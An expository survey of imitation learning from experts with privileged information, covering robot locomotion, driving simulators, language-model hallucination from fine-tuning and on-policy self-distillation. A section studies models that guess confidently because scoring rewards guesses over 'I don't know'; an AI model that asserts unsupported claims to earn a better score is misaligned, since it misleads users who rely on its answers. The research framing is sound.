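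Any such guidance can become harmful if the expert is misleading enough. In one task, a robot finger has to find the larger of two bumps, and the expert, which knows which is larger, goes directly to it. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty of 100 for settling on the larger bump without having touched the smaller one. In this version, reinforcement learning without an expert beat COSIL, and ADVISOR failed completely.

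### Impossibly good experts

Walsman and colleagues (2023) call an expert "impossibly good" when its performance depends on information the learner can't get. According to Mammadov and colleagues, the Walsman group's method first trains an imitator in the usual way, which leaves it flawed. It then estimates the imitator's value function and uses this to guide the exploration of a new policy trained from scratch.

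Li and colleagues instead describe the method as adjusting the reward using the expert's value function. This difference matters when the learner has to find hidden information. A common adjustment adds a bonus at each step equal to the change in value, $\gamma V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)$. These bonuses largely cancel over an episode, so they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

In Tiger Door, an imitator can only guess until it sees where the hazard is. After that, it can go straight to the goal, provided its training included such situations. The imitator's value therefore rises by about 60 points when the button reveals the hazard, and the new policy gets an immediate bonus for pressing it. The expert's value would hardly change, because the expert knew the location all along, so a bonus based on that value would give the new policy no reason to press the button.

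### Using privileged information only to judge

Many reinforcement learning methods train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the expected return, which helps separate good actions from lucky ones during training. Only the actor is needed after training, so the critic can use information the actor lacks. The asymmetric method that Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017 works this way.

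A critic that takes only the state as input can mislead an actor that relies on memory. In the tiger problem, listening doesn't move the tiger, so this critic gives the same value before and after, and estimates that listening only loses 1 point. If the critic also took the history as input, its value would rise from 50 before listening to 100 after, and it would correctly estimate a net gain of 49 points. The state alone is enough only in special cases, such as when the history already reveals the state.

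Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that once the critic sees the history, engineers can add any signal that depends on the state without biasing the training. Call the signal $i$. The actor chooses its action $a$ from the history $h$ alone, so averaging over the possible signals gives back the ordinary value:

$$\mathbb E_{i\mid h}\big[Q(h,i,a)\big]=Q(h,a).$$

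Training therefore moves the actor in the correct direction on average, whether the signal is the full state, one extra sensor, or even the action an expert would take, or any other signal. The critic can thus use an expert's advice without the actor ever copying it. The proof assumes that the critic's values are exact, but a trained network's values never quite are.

A good signal makes the critic's estimates less noisy, but more information isn't always better. Ebi and colleagues compared critics on 12 tasks, with 20 runs each. Critics with selected signals did best on most memory tasks, while full-state critics did slightly better on some navigation tasks. On one memory task, an ordinary critic with no privileged information did best.

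To study the choice of signal, Ebi and colleagues built an artificial problem with five hidden features, of which the actor saw two. The reward depended almost entirely on two of the three it didn't see. Total reward over training was about 106,000 with an ordinary critic, 119,000 with a critic that saw all five features, and 123,000 with a critic that saw all but the irrelevant one. The standard deviations were 16,000 to 18,000 across ten runs, so the ranking of the last two is uncertain. They also propose tests for picking out useful signals. One of these can be run before training, and checks whether a signal helps explain returns that the history and action don't.

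### Which methods can learn to look?

The table below summarises why each method might lead the learner to gather information, and what the method requires. All the methods except the blindfolded expert need an environment where the learner can practise, usually a simulator.

| Method | What it requires | Why the learner might look |
|---|---|---|
| A2D | Reward and a trainable expert | The expert trains on the learner's reward |
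| Penalised expert | Reward, a trainable expert and paired observations | Looking reduces later penalties |
| Guided policy optimization | Reward and a trainable guide | Exact updates match learning from reward |
| RAIL | Reward, a trainable expert and paired observations | The expert loses its private view |
| Blindfolded expert | New demonstrations | The expert has to look too |
| ADVISOR | Reward and an expert to query | Reward takes over where copying fails |
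| COSIL | Reward and an expert to query | Reward can outweigh the penalty |
| Asymmetric critic | Reward and a privileged signal | The critic can credit looking |

A learner with a reason to look may still not discover how. Pressing the button in Tiger Door helps only if the learner then uses what it reveals, and the learner can practise using that information only after pressing the button. In Warrington and colleagues' experiments, direct reinforcement learning from images did not find a good policy for either grid world within the training budget, even with a critic that was given the state. That critic was given only the state, so the result doesn't test the improved version.

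An expert can help with this problem because it already knows what to do once the information is available. In Car-Flag, a learner that has visited the blue flag can follow the expert to the green one, so it only has to learn the detour to the blue flag by trial and error. If the detour is long and brings no reward along the way, the learner may still never find it. A blindfolded human avoids the problem because a person usually understands the need to look first.

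### What a constrained expert gives up

An expert trained to be copied by a less informed learner often performs worse than it could. Some loss is unavoidable if the learner is to copy the expert exactly, as with the shore route on the frozen lake. But in the RAIL comparison, the penalised expert lost more than it had to. Its average return in QuarterCheetah was 963, compared with 2,187 for an unconstrained expert, while RAIL's learner reached 2,510 without the expert's extra information.

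An agent can also match the expert's success rate while taking more moves. In Corners, on the nine-by-nine grid, an expert that knows the target reaches it in 4 moves. An agent that has to check the corners in turn needs 4, 12, 20 or 28 moves, an average of 16. Both always succeed within the 60-move limit.

These changes to training aren't worthwhile if the learner loses little by copying the original expert. Nguyen and colleagues found that behavioural cloning beat both COSIL and ADVISOR in a large grid maze where the best routes for the expert and the learner were nearly the same.

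A constrained expert also suits only learners with similar sensors, so engineers who later add a better camera may have to retrain the expert. Changing the task can be easier. Mammadov and colleagues trained RAIL's encoders on one task, froze them, and then used only the expert's observations to train a new policy for a different task in the same environment. The learner could use the new policy immediately, and the policy did at least as well as direct reinforcement learning on the new task.

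## How well does it work in robots and vehicles?

Asymmetric imitation works well on real walking robots and has recently worked on a real robot hand. In driving, the best-known results come from simulators, where learners still fall well short of their experts on long routes. One reason is that a slippery floor affects a robot's joints within a fraction of a second, while a child behind a truck doesn't appear in a car's camera until it may be too late to stop.

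### From a simulator to an oily floor

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) taught a 12-kilogram four-legged robot to walk without cameras. They used the usual two stages, training an expert on a simulator's state and then a learner on sensor readings.

The expert receives everything the robot can measure about itself: its joint angles and speeds, the tilt of its body, which feet are touching the ground, and its previous action. It also receives 17 numbers that the real robot can't measure, which describe the mass and position of its load, the strength of each of its 12 motors, the friction of the ground, and the local height of the terrain. One network compresses the 17 numbers into eight. A second network combines those eight with the robot's own measurements and outputs a target angle for each joint. Reinforcement learning trained both networks together over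 1.2 billion simulated steps, which took about a day on a desktop computer.

The learner keeps the second network but does not receive the 17 numbers. A new network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the eight compressed numbers $z_t$ from the robot's last half-second of measurements and actions, 50 readings in all, by minimising the squared error $\|\hat z_t-z_t\|^2$. During this stage the simulated robot walks using the module's estimates, which are useless at first, while the simulator supplies the correct numbers for every situation the robot gets into. This is DAgger, except that the learner copies the expert's summary of the hidden facts instead of its actions. This stage took another three hours.

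The history is informative because a joint never moves exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the load, the motors and the ground. Kumar and colleagues trained the module on the learner's own episodes because the expert's episodes would have contained only smooth walking. This also guards against self-delusion, since a module trained on the expert's episodes could learn to infer friction from the expert's gait instead of from slipping feet.

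To test the real robot, the researchers poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the robot's feet in plastic. In one run, the robot began to slip after about two seconds, and two of the module's eight numbers changed in response. The robot then returned to roughly its earlier rhythm, with slightly more torque at the knee, and the two numbers stayed at their new values. The robot crossed the oil in 90% of runs.

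In simulation, the learner succeeded in 73.5% of episodes and the expert in 76.2%, even though the hidden conditions changed about once a second. A policy trained to cope with all conditions without estimating them succeeded in 62.4%, and a learner that tried to estimate the original 17 numbers succeeded in 56.5%. Some combinations of load, motor strength and friction affect the robot the same way, so the learner can't distinguish them and doesn't need to.

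### Where the recipe came from

The recipe is often called "learning by cheating", after *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), a driving study in the open-source simulator CARLA. The privileged driver saw an overhead map, 64 metres on each side, that showed lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. It learned from four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. The learner had one forward-facing camera, its speed, and a command such as "turn left". The table shows how often the learner reached its destination in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather.

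| How the camera-based learner was trained | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Copying the autopilot directly | 20% |
| Copying the privileged driver on recorded routes | 16% |
| Copying the privileged driver on the learner's own episodes | 64% |
| Recorded routes, with answers for every command | 96% |
| The learner's own episodes, with answers for every command | 100% |

Privileged information brought no benefit until the researchers used the expert to supply training data that the recordings lacked. In each situation, the learner also trained on where the expert would steer if it had to turn left, turn right, go straight or follow the lane.

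The perfect score doesn't show that the learner drove safely, because this benchmark counted a trip as successful even if the car hit something or ran a red light. On a stricter benchmark that counted serious collisions as failures, the learner succeeded in 85% of trips in dense traffic. That fell to 39% after an update to the simulator's graphics and pedestrians. In the updated simulator, the privileged driver succeeded in only 45% of trips and the autopilot in 59%, so the experts accounted for much of the shortfall. On empty streets in unfamiliar weather, the privileged driver always arrived but the learner arrived on only 70% of trips, which suggests that it had trouble interpreting the camera image.

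Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) applied this method to walking on rough ground in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*. Their expert received the height of the terrain at nine points around each foot, the contact forces and the friction, while the learner received two seconds of readings from its joints and motion sensors. A similar network with a shorter memory, trained by reinforcement learning without a privileged expert, never learned to balance. The finished controller ran two real robots through four 60-minute missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure.

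Newer systems have overtaken all three. Lee and colleagues' controller adjusted leg motions that engineers had designed in advance. A year later, Kumar and colleagues no longer needed such motions. Both robots were blind, whereas more recent ones use depth cameras. The controller in *Beyond Fixed Visual History* (2026) varies how it uses past images according to the robot's motion. It succeeded in 78.4% of tests, compared with 58.2% for the best controller with a fixed visual history, and completed 23 of 25 real-world trials. In driving, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) places *Learning by Cheating* in a second phase of the field's development. Other systems have since also learned from the movements of surrounding vehicles, and the strongest learners in CARLA now combine cameras with laser scanners and radar.

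### Why walking and touch suit the recipe

The earlier results on averaging and self-delusion still apply to these robots, but walking avoids the worst cases because the hidden facts quickly affect the sensors. Lee and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the terrain from the learner's internal activity. When a front foot struck a step, the reconstruction showed higher ground ahead, with more uncertainty. On the next swing, the robot lifted its left front foot as high as 22.5 centimetres, compared with 12.9 on flat ground, a reflex that nobody had programmed. A longer memory made little difference on uniform slopes but helped a great deal on steps, especially when the hind legs reached a step that the front legs had already found.

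A walking robot also gets information about the ground from every step, so it needs no detour like the one to the button in Tiger Door. Averaging does less harm here too, because a step suited to medium friction often works on ground that is somewhat more or less slippery. And because the learner trains on its own stumbles, it practices recovering from wrong estimates.

Sometimes the evidence the learner needs appears only in a sensor that simulators reproduce badly. Chen, Mukadam and colleagues (2026), in *PTLD*, trained a robot hand to rotate an object with its fingertips. If the object slips, the fingers may keep moving the same way, so the joint angles may not reveal the slip, but the forces on the fingertips change. The researchers therefore trained the learner on data from a real hand. They first trained an expert in simulation, giving it the object's position and orientation, then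 ran it on the real hand while four cameras tracked the object and 368 sensors on the hand recorded touch. The learner was trained to reproduce the expert's internal encoding from half a second of touch and finger positions, so the finished policy doesn't need the cameras. The researchers collected about three hours of manipulation data over three rounds, with partly trained learners controlling the hand in the later rounds.

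Touch made the hidden state much easier to infer. The average error in estimating how far the object had recently turned fell from 0.95 to 0.26 radians (about 54 to 15 degrees). Chen, Mukadam and colleagues report a 182% improvement on the rotation task over policies that relied on joint sensors. A learner given the same real-world training, but with joint readings instead of touch, did much worse, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. With a cube, the learner outperformed its expert, probably because the expert's camera tracking drifted.

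The evidence is weaker for a harder task, in which the hand had to turn an object to a series of target orientations. The policy with touch reached an average of 3.3 targets, compared with 2.1 for the policy without it. But each policy had only ten trials, and the results varied so much that the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

The same study suggests that the simulated part of the recipe no longer needs two stages. Its single-stage method trains an actor with a privileged critic and adds a loss that pulls the actor's encoding towards the critic's. With joint sensors alone, the resulting policy scored 141.9 on simulated rotation, compared with 139.0 for the RMA recipe. When both policies also received the object's pose, they scored 168.6 and 153.1 respectively.

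### Hidden pedestrians and unstated routes

A car's sensors may never have detected a pedestrian behind a van, and they can't reveal a route the car hasn't been given. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) measured how much such differences between expert and learner matter in CARLA. They began with a rule-based expert that knew the exact position and motion of every road user and followed a detailed route. The learner had cameras, a laser scanner and a single target point ahead.

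To reduce the difference in visibility, the researchers first hid from the expert any road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view, adjusting for weather and time of day. To reduce the difference in certainty, they made the expert brake for nearby hazards without relying on exact speeds, drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming traffic when turning. To reduce the difference in intent, they changed the learner's network to process the target point together with the scene instead of at the end, and gave it the previous and next target points as well as the current one.

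The table shows the driving score after each change, with the gain in brackets. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction.

| Change, added in order | Routes of about 2 km | Routes of about 150 m |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert and learner | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert's visibility and certainty reduced | 34.1 (+11.5) | 84.9 (+1.4) |
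| Target point processed with the scene | 40.7 (+6.7) | 87.3 (+2.3) |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 (+1.4) | 89.3 (+2.0) |

The largest gain came from changing the demonstrations while keeping the network and the amount of data the same. The researchers changed visibility and certainty together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Each score is an average over three trained models, and the last gain on the long routes is within the variation between models.

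Making the expert easier to copy barely changed its scores, which stayed at 73 on the long routes and fell from 97.0 to 96.8 on the short ones. However, the share of the long routes it completed fell from 100% to 93%. This trade-off was much better than that of the penalised expert in the RAIL comparison, but it required hand-written rules specific to driving.

When given a single target point in the next lane, the original learner would steer hard towards it and ignore the traffic, even in clear weather on an open road. Giving the learner more of the route helped, but it made the learner stray from its route more often. The original learner had also used the target point to find its way back after drifting off course.

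Hiding a pedestrian from the expert removes braking that the learner couldn't have predicted, but it doesn't by itself teach caution. An expert that can't see behind a truck may drive past at full speed. Either someone has to write a rule for slowing down, or the expert has to learn from the learner's collisions, as in Warrington and colleagues' test with the child and the truck.

### What has been shown outside the simulator?

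Walking robots have the strongest real-world record. Lee and colleagues trained their robots only on rigid simulated ground, but the robots walked through mud, snow, running water and thick vegetation. Kumar and colleagues' robot crossed sand and mud without a failure. It also carried up to 12 kilograms, its own weight, after training with loads of at most six. It succeeded in only 70% of trials on the stairs of a hiking trail.

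*Learning by Cheating* and *LEAD* both left closed-loop tests on real roads to future work. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues used simulated data to help train planners for three benchmarks built from real driving. Scores rose slightly on all three, including from 85.4 to 86.4 on one and from 28.3 to 31.4 on a harder version. But they took only the perception labels from the simulator, such as where other vehicles were, and left out the expert's driving, so they did not test whether a better-matched expert would improve a real car's decisions.

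### What success rates conceal

Robot trials are expensive, so researchers often run too few to detect rare failures. Kumar and colleagues ran five trials of each indoor test, or only two when a controller failed badly. At the usual 95% confidence level, five successes in five trials are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. Even the four missions that each lasted an hour without a failure, counted as four hours of walking, are compatible with an average of one failure every 80 minutes.

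An average score can also hide errors. After training on a larger dataset with more sensors, the best *LEAD* learner scored 95.2 on the short routes, nearly matching the expert's 96.8. But it completed only 86.8% of those routes without an infraction, compared with 96.6% for the expert, so it failed this stricter test almost four times as often.

Such errors look unimportant in short tests. If infractions were independent and equally frequent on longer drives, a learner that completed 86.8% of 150-metre routes without an infraction would do so on about 15% of two-kilometre routes. On the long routes, the best learner scored 62 and the expert 73. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to cloning, since their learner never trained on its own episodes. They also tested it in an unfamiliar town on routes averaging 12.4 kilometres, where it scored 4.0 on a distance-adjusted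 version of the score and the original expert scored 58.5. Adding that town to the training data raised the learner's score only to 14.7.

Tests may miss the most serious errors. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would walk off a cliff if commanded to, a flaw that no number of successful trials on mud, snow and stairs would reveal. The robot can't detect the edge from its joints until a foot steps over it, and by then it can't use what it has learned.

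## What do language models learn from writers who knew more?

A language model learns to continue text, and the people who wrote that text usually knew things that the preceding words don't reveal. Training on this text is behavioural cloning in which the writer is the expert, each word is an action, and the writer's knowledge, intentions and sources are privileged information. When the model has no information about a topic, it tends to produce the kind of statement an informed writer would have made and guess the details.

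### How a claim becomes evidence for itself

Ortega and colleagues imagine a conversation between a customer and a fast-food AI. The customer asks what is on the menu, and the AI answers cheeseburgers. The customer says it's tacos, and the AI agrees. When the customer asks again, the AI goes back to answering cheeseburgers.

The first answer is a guess, because nobody has shown the model the menu. But in the text it learned from, people who said what was on a menu had usually read it. Suppose cheeseburgers and tacos are equally likely, and a clerk who names the dish is right 95% of the time. If the model answers "cheeseburgers" and then treats that answer as a clerk's, it raises the probability of cheeseburgers from 50% to 95%, when it should have stayed at 50%.

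The error also weakens corrections. Suppose a customer who names the dish is right 90% of the time. After the customer says "tacos", the probability of cheeseburgers should be 10%, but a model that counts its own earlier claim as evidence puts it at 68%. If the model then agreed about tacos, it would count that as evidence too, which would cancel its first answer. The imagined conversation, in which the AI returns to cheeseburgers, therefore exaggerates the problem.

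As with the bandit described earlier, the remedy is to leave the probability of the model's own words out of the update. This is awkward in a conversation because either party could produce any word, so the model has to learn how to treat each word in both cases. Three binary symbols have eight possible histories, but 64 if each symbol may be either observed or self-generated. Ortega and colleagues also warn that if a model's output ends up in its next training set, training on it will only confirm the model's delusions.

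### Delusion and incoherence in simulated agents

One way to turn a predictive model into an agent is to condition it on success and carry out the actions it predicts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this can fail even if the predictions are perfect.

Auto-suggestive delusion is a name for self-delusion in a model that generates its own actions. For example, a language model with no information about who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell", then treat the name in its own answer as evidence of who the author is and base further claims on it.

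Predictor-policy incoherence means choosing an action as if a less competent agent will choose the later ones. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which a player picks diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with diamonds win only a quarter of the time, because most of them pick hearts later. Two-thirds of the winning games therefore start with hearts, so a model conditioned on winning starts with hearts two-thirds of the time. But if the model started with diamonds, it would always win, because it would keep picking diamonds, as in every winning game that starts with diamonds.

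Further training on the model's own winning games gradually corrects this. The rules of the game imply that the share of its games starting with diamonds rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges to an optimal policy if the model sees the whole state and starts with some chance of taking every action.

Retraining also removes auto-suggestive delusion if the new data include real outcomes. For example, if a model copies a stock trader who always profits from private information, records of the model's own trades will include losses, which the trader's records never do. Retraining a model on its own unchecked text doesn't provide this correction.

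Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. Ten digits of the code never change, and the other five are random in each game. The experts know the whole code, so in their games the padlock opens as soon as they finish. A small model trained on those games was far too confident that its own attempts had worked. Training the model on its own games, labelled with the true result, cut the divergence between its predictions and the real chance of success from 1.39 to 0.18.

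However, the share of padlocks it opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. Flipping each of the five unknown switches once tries six of their 32 settings, or 19%, so the retrained model apparently still didn't search much further than that. A model trained without expert games opened only 0.05%, so the demonstrations did help.

Douglas and colleagues also trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and conditioned it on winning. Its average score when moving first against a random opponent rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games. But the measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63, so something other than reduced incoherence may explain the improvement. Neither game involves language, and they leave tests on full-scale language models to future work.

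### Copying an answer without its source

Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on example answers. Leo Gao's essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) argues that a model trained this way copies the confidence of the people who wrote the answers. Knowledgeable people seldom need to ask questions, so the model seldom asks them either, even when it knows less. Instead it guesses the missing fact and continues as if it had observed it. An expert who knows the answer never demonstrates saying "I don't know", just as the informed expert in Tiger Door never demonstrates pressing the button.

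John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk reported by the technology news site The Decoder. If a model has learned that *Star Wars* is science fiction, training it to answer "Sci-Fi" teaches it to use what it has learned, but if it has never encountered the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training it to answer "Solo" teaches it to give answers it hasn't learned.

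The model can also know something that the writer doesn't, and copying the writer's "I don't know" can then teach it to withhold the answer. Writers usually can't tell what the model knows. Schulman suggested using demonstrations to teach a model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

### The first controlled tests

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a Google model, PaLM 2-S, on short factual questions. They classed a fact as unknown if the original model never gave the right answer, even when sampled 16 times with each of ten prompts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, its accuracy on new questions fell. According to a formula fitted to the results, accuracy is about 36% if the model learns every example in a training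 set where half the facts are unknown, and about 41% if it learns only the known half. Stopping training early avoided most of the drop in accuracy.

They also replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 per 100 test questions, but correct answers also fell, from 43 to about 36.

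In the main experiment, long training on unknown facts alone damaged the model's existing knowledge. Its accuracy on the facts it had originally known best was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% with early stopping. The experiment doesn't show whether unknown facts make a model more willing to guess, because without the new labels the model answered every question anyway.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested guessing more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, using Llama 2 7B. They proposed that a model learns one "blind guess" for all the training questions it can't answer, and falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar. This guess is the implicit policy for a learner whose inputs reveal nothing about the answer. In a multiple-choice test, they arranged the training data so that the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar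 questions and C for the other half. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved towards the same even split.

Kang and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions, labelling the unfamiliar ones "I don't know", and the model then gave that answer mainly to unfamiliar questions. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. This supports both parts of Schulman's argument, since "I don't know" examples help only if they match what the model doesn't know.

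### Does new knowledge teach guessing or damage old knowledge?

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) confirmed that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know causes errors. It used twelve reasoning tasks and found that the errors spread to unrelated tasks, especially when the model knew none of the facts of a given type. Gekhman and colleagues had attributed a similar spread to models learning to give unsupported answers.

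Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a different main cause. They reproduced the loss of accuracy in newer models, then taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points for realistic names but by no more than four for codes. If the model were simply learning to assert things it didn't know, both kinds should have done similar harm. The researchers conclude that learning about a new name disturbs what the model has stored about similar names.

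That comparison is inconclusive, because a model could learn to guess about strings that look like codes without guessing about ordinary names. Better evidence comes from a remedy that penalised changes in the model's outputs relative to an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, but its accuracy on old ones fell by about two points instead of 15. Learning to assert the new facts was therefore probably not the main cause of the drop.

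Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model previously answered that question correctly. Their results therefore change how we should interpret the 2024 accuracy losses, but the researchers did not test whether copying makes a model invent facts it never knew.

### Cutting answers down to what the model knows

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues examined that question in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), using 3,468 real prompts with answers written by people. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on different versions of the answers, then had each fine-tuned model write biographies of 500 people. In one version, they removed claims that the original model considered improbable. In another, they asked the original model several questions about each claim and removed the claims it couldn't recall consistently. They also tried replacing the human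 answers to factual questions with the model's own.

The table gives their counts of refusals and supported claims. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from their percentages.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 |
| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
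| Unrecalled claims removed | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

Removing low-probability claims is the clearest test of the copying argument. It cut unsupported claims by about a third and barely changed supported claims or refusals. Using the model's own answers didn't help, probably because those answers already contained guesses.

Removing unrecalled claims prevented far more errors but also halved the number of supported claims. Part of the effect comes from new examples of refusal, since the rewriting system could replace an answer with a refusal when too little of it remained. Nearly all the refusals were about people the ordinary fine-tuned model made false claims about. But in a second test with a wider range of subjects, the model also refused some questions about well-known subjects.

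These 2026 experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how large the effect is in today's leading systems.

### Scoring that rewards guesses

A model may also make false statements because guessing earns a better score. Vempala argues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training after the initial text-prediction stage encourages false statements when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth making. He also concludes, in theoretical work with researchers at OpenAI, that the text-prediction stage encourages errors.

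In a reinforcement learning experiment by Kang and colleagues, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but increasingly abstained when doing so scored 0. Abstaining is then the better choice if the model's chance of being right is below 60%. Changing either the demonstrations or the reward can therefore reduce guessing, and both may contribute to guessing in the same model.

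The explanations make different predictions about where errors should appear and what should reduce them:

| Explanation | Where errors should appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Copying informed writers | Questions the model could never answer | Matching the demonstrations to what the model knows |
| Interference from new facts | Questions it used to answer correctly | Learning the same facts with less change to other outputs |
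| Scoring that rewards guesses | Questions where a guess might earn points | Penalising errors more than abstaining |

A useful experiment would vary the demonstrations and the scoring separately, using the same model and questions. To test for self-delusion, an experimenter could also insert a randomly chosen answer into the model's own text and measure how much the probability the model assigns to that answer rises. Because a random choice gives no evidence about the truth, any increase would be an error.

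### When the model can read what the writer read

The asymmetry is small when the prompt contains the information the writer used. For example, a model given a report to summarise has nearly the same evidence as a person summarising it. Becker and colleagues therefore left the human answers unchanged for tasks such as summarising. Schulman also proposed having models retrieve and cite sources, which would supply some of the missing information.

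Giving a model everything a writer knew is hard, and *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* warns that omissions go unnoticed because the model fills them with guesses. Even the same information may not be enough if the writer is better at using it. For example, someone good at mental arithmetic may never use a calculator in their demonstrations, so a model that copies them won't use one either, even when it gets the sums wrong.

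## What happens when a model is taught by a copy that has seen the answer?

A language model can get better at mathematics by imitating a copy of itself that has the solution in its prompt, although much of the improvement doesn't depend on the prompt containing the right solution. Researchers call this method on-policy self-distillation. The learner and the expert start as the same network, so the expert's only advantage is the extra information in its prompt, whereas a human writer's knowledge may differ from the model's in many ways. The evidence comes from preprints released between February and September 2026, on models with at most about eight billion parameters.

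### One problem, word by word

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, describe the usual recipe. The learner receives a problem $x$ and writes an attempt $y$. A frozen copy of the original model receives the problem, a reference solution $r$ and the learner's attempt. It writes nothing itself, but at each position $t$ it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word). Training moves the learner's probabilities towards the copy's by minimising

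$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\frac1{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,r,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the learner's current weights, $\theta_0$ for the original ones, and $y_{<t}$ for the attempt up to that point. The procedure closely resembles DAgger, with the informed copy as the expert.

Suppose the problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 2 or 3. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, but 16 are multiples of both, so the answer is 67. The learner writes "50 + 33" and must choose between "−", to remove the overlap, and "=". If the learner gives "−" a probability of 30% and the informed copy gives it 90%, the divergence at that position is 0.79, and reducing it makes the learner more likely to write "−". This lesson is useful because the learner can work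 out the overlap from the problem and get into the habit of looking for it.

If the learner has already written "50 + 33 =", the informed copy may favour "67", the answer in its prompt, although the sum is 83. A learner that imitates this choice is trained to write a correct answer after incorrect working, and on a new problem it will have no answer to copy.

Many implementations also cap each word's contribution to the loss, usually at 0.05. Hossain and colleagues prove that this can backfire, because once a word reaches the cap, training lowers its raw score instead of raising its probability. In the two-word example, "−" contributes 0.99, far above the cap, so capped training would make "=" more likely. With more candidate words, the probability can still move in the right direction. In their measurements, the cap affected about 30% of tokens.

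### Training both roles together

In the preprint *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (February 2026), Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues apply the idea to agents that call software tools to plan trips or serve customers. Companies often hide the reasoning of their best models, so a developer who wants to imitate one can record only its actions. Penaloza and colleagues therefore gave the informed copy a record of a successful run by a much larger model, DeepSeek-chat-v3.1. The record was either the complete tool calls, the names of the tools alone, or a hint that the smaller model wrote after reading the run.

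Their method, π-Distill, does not freeze the informed copy. One set of weights plays both roles, and training maximises $\alpha J_E+(1-\alpha)J_L$, where

$$J_E=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_E}[R(y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_L),\qquad J_L=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_E}\Big[\frac{\pi_L(y)}{\pi_E(y)}R(y)\Big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_L).$$

The informed role $\pi_E$ produces the training episodes, and $R$ is the reward. $J_E$ trains the informed role to earn reward while staying close to the learner, as with the penalised expert described earlier. $J_L$ trains the learner to produce the actions that earned reward, without seeing the record. When $\alpha=1$, training uses only $J_E$, and the learner improves only because it shares the informed role's weights.

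Penaloza and colleagues also tested self-distillation with a reward, in which the learner acts for itself and is penalized for departing from the informed copy. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs. None of the models trained on airline tasks.

| Training | Travel planning | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
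| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Copying runs with their reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| Self-distillation with reward | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| π-Distill, $\alpha=0$ | 40.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% |
| π-Distill, $\alpha=0.5$ | 41.1% | 30.6% | 7.3% |
| π-Distill, $\alpha=1$ | 44.1% | 29.7% | 9.3% |

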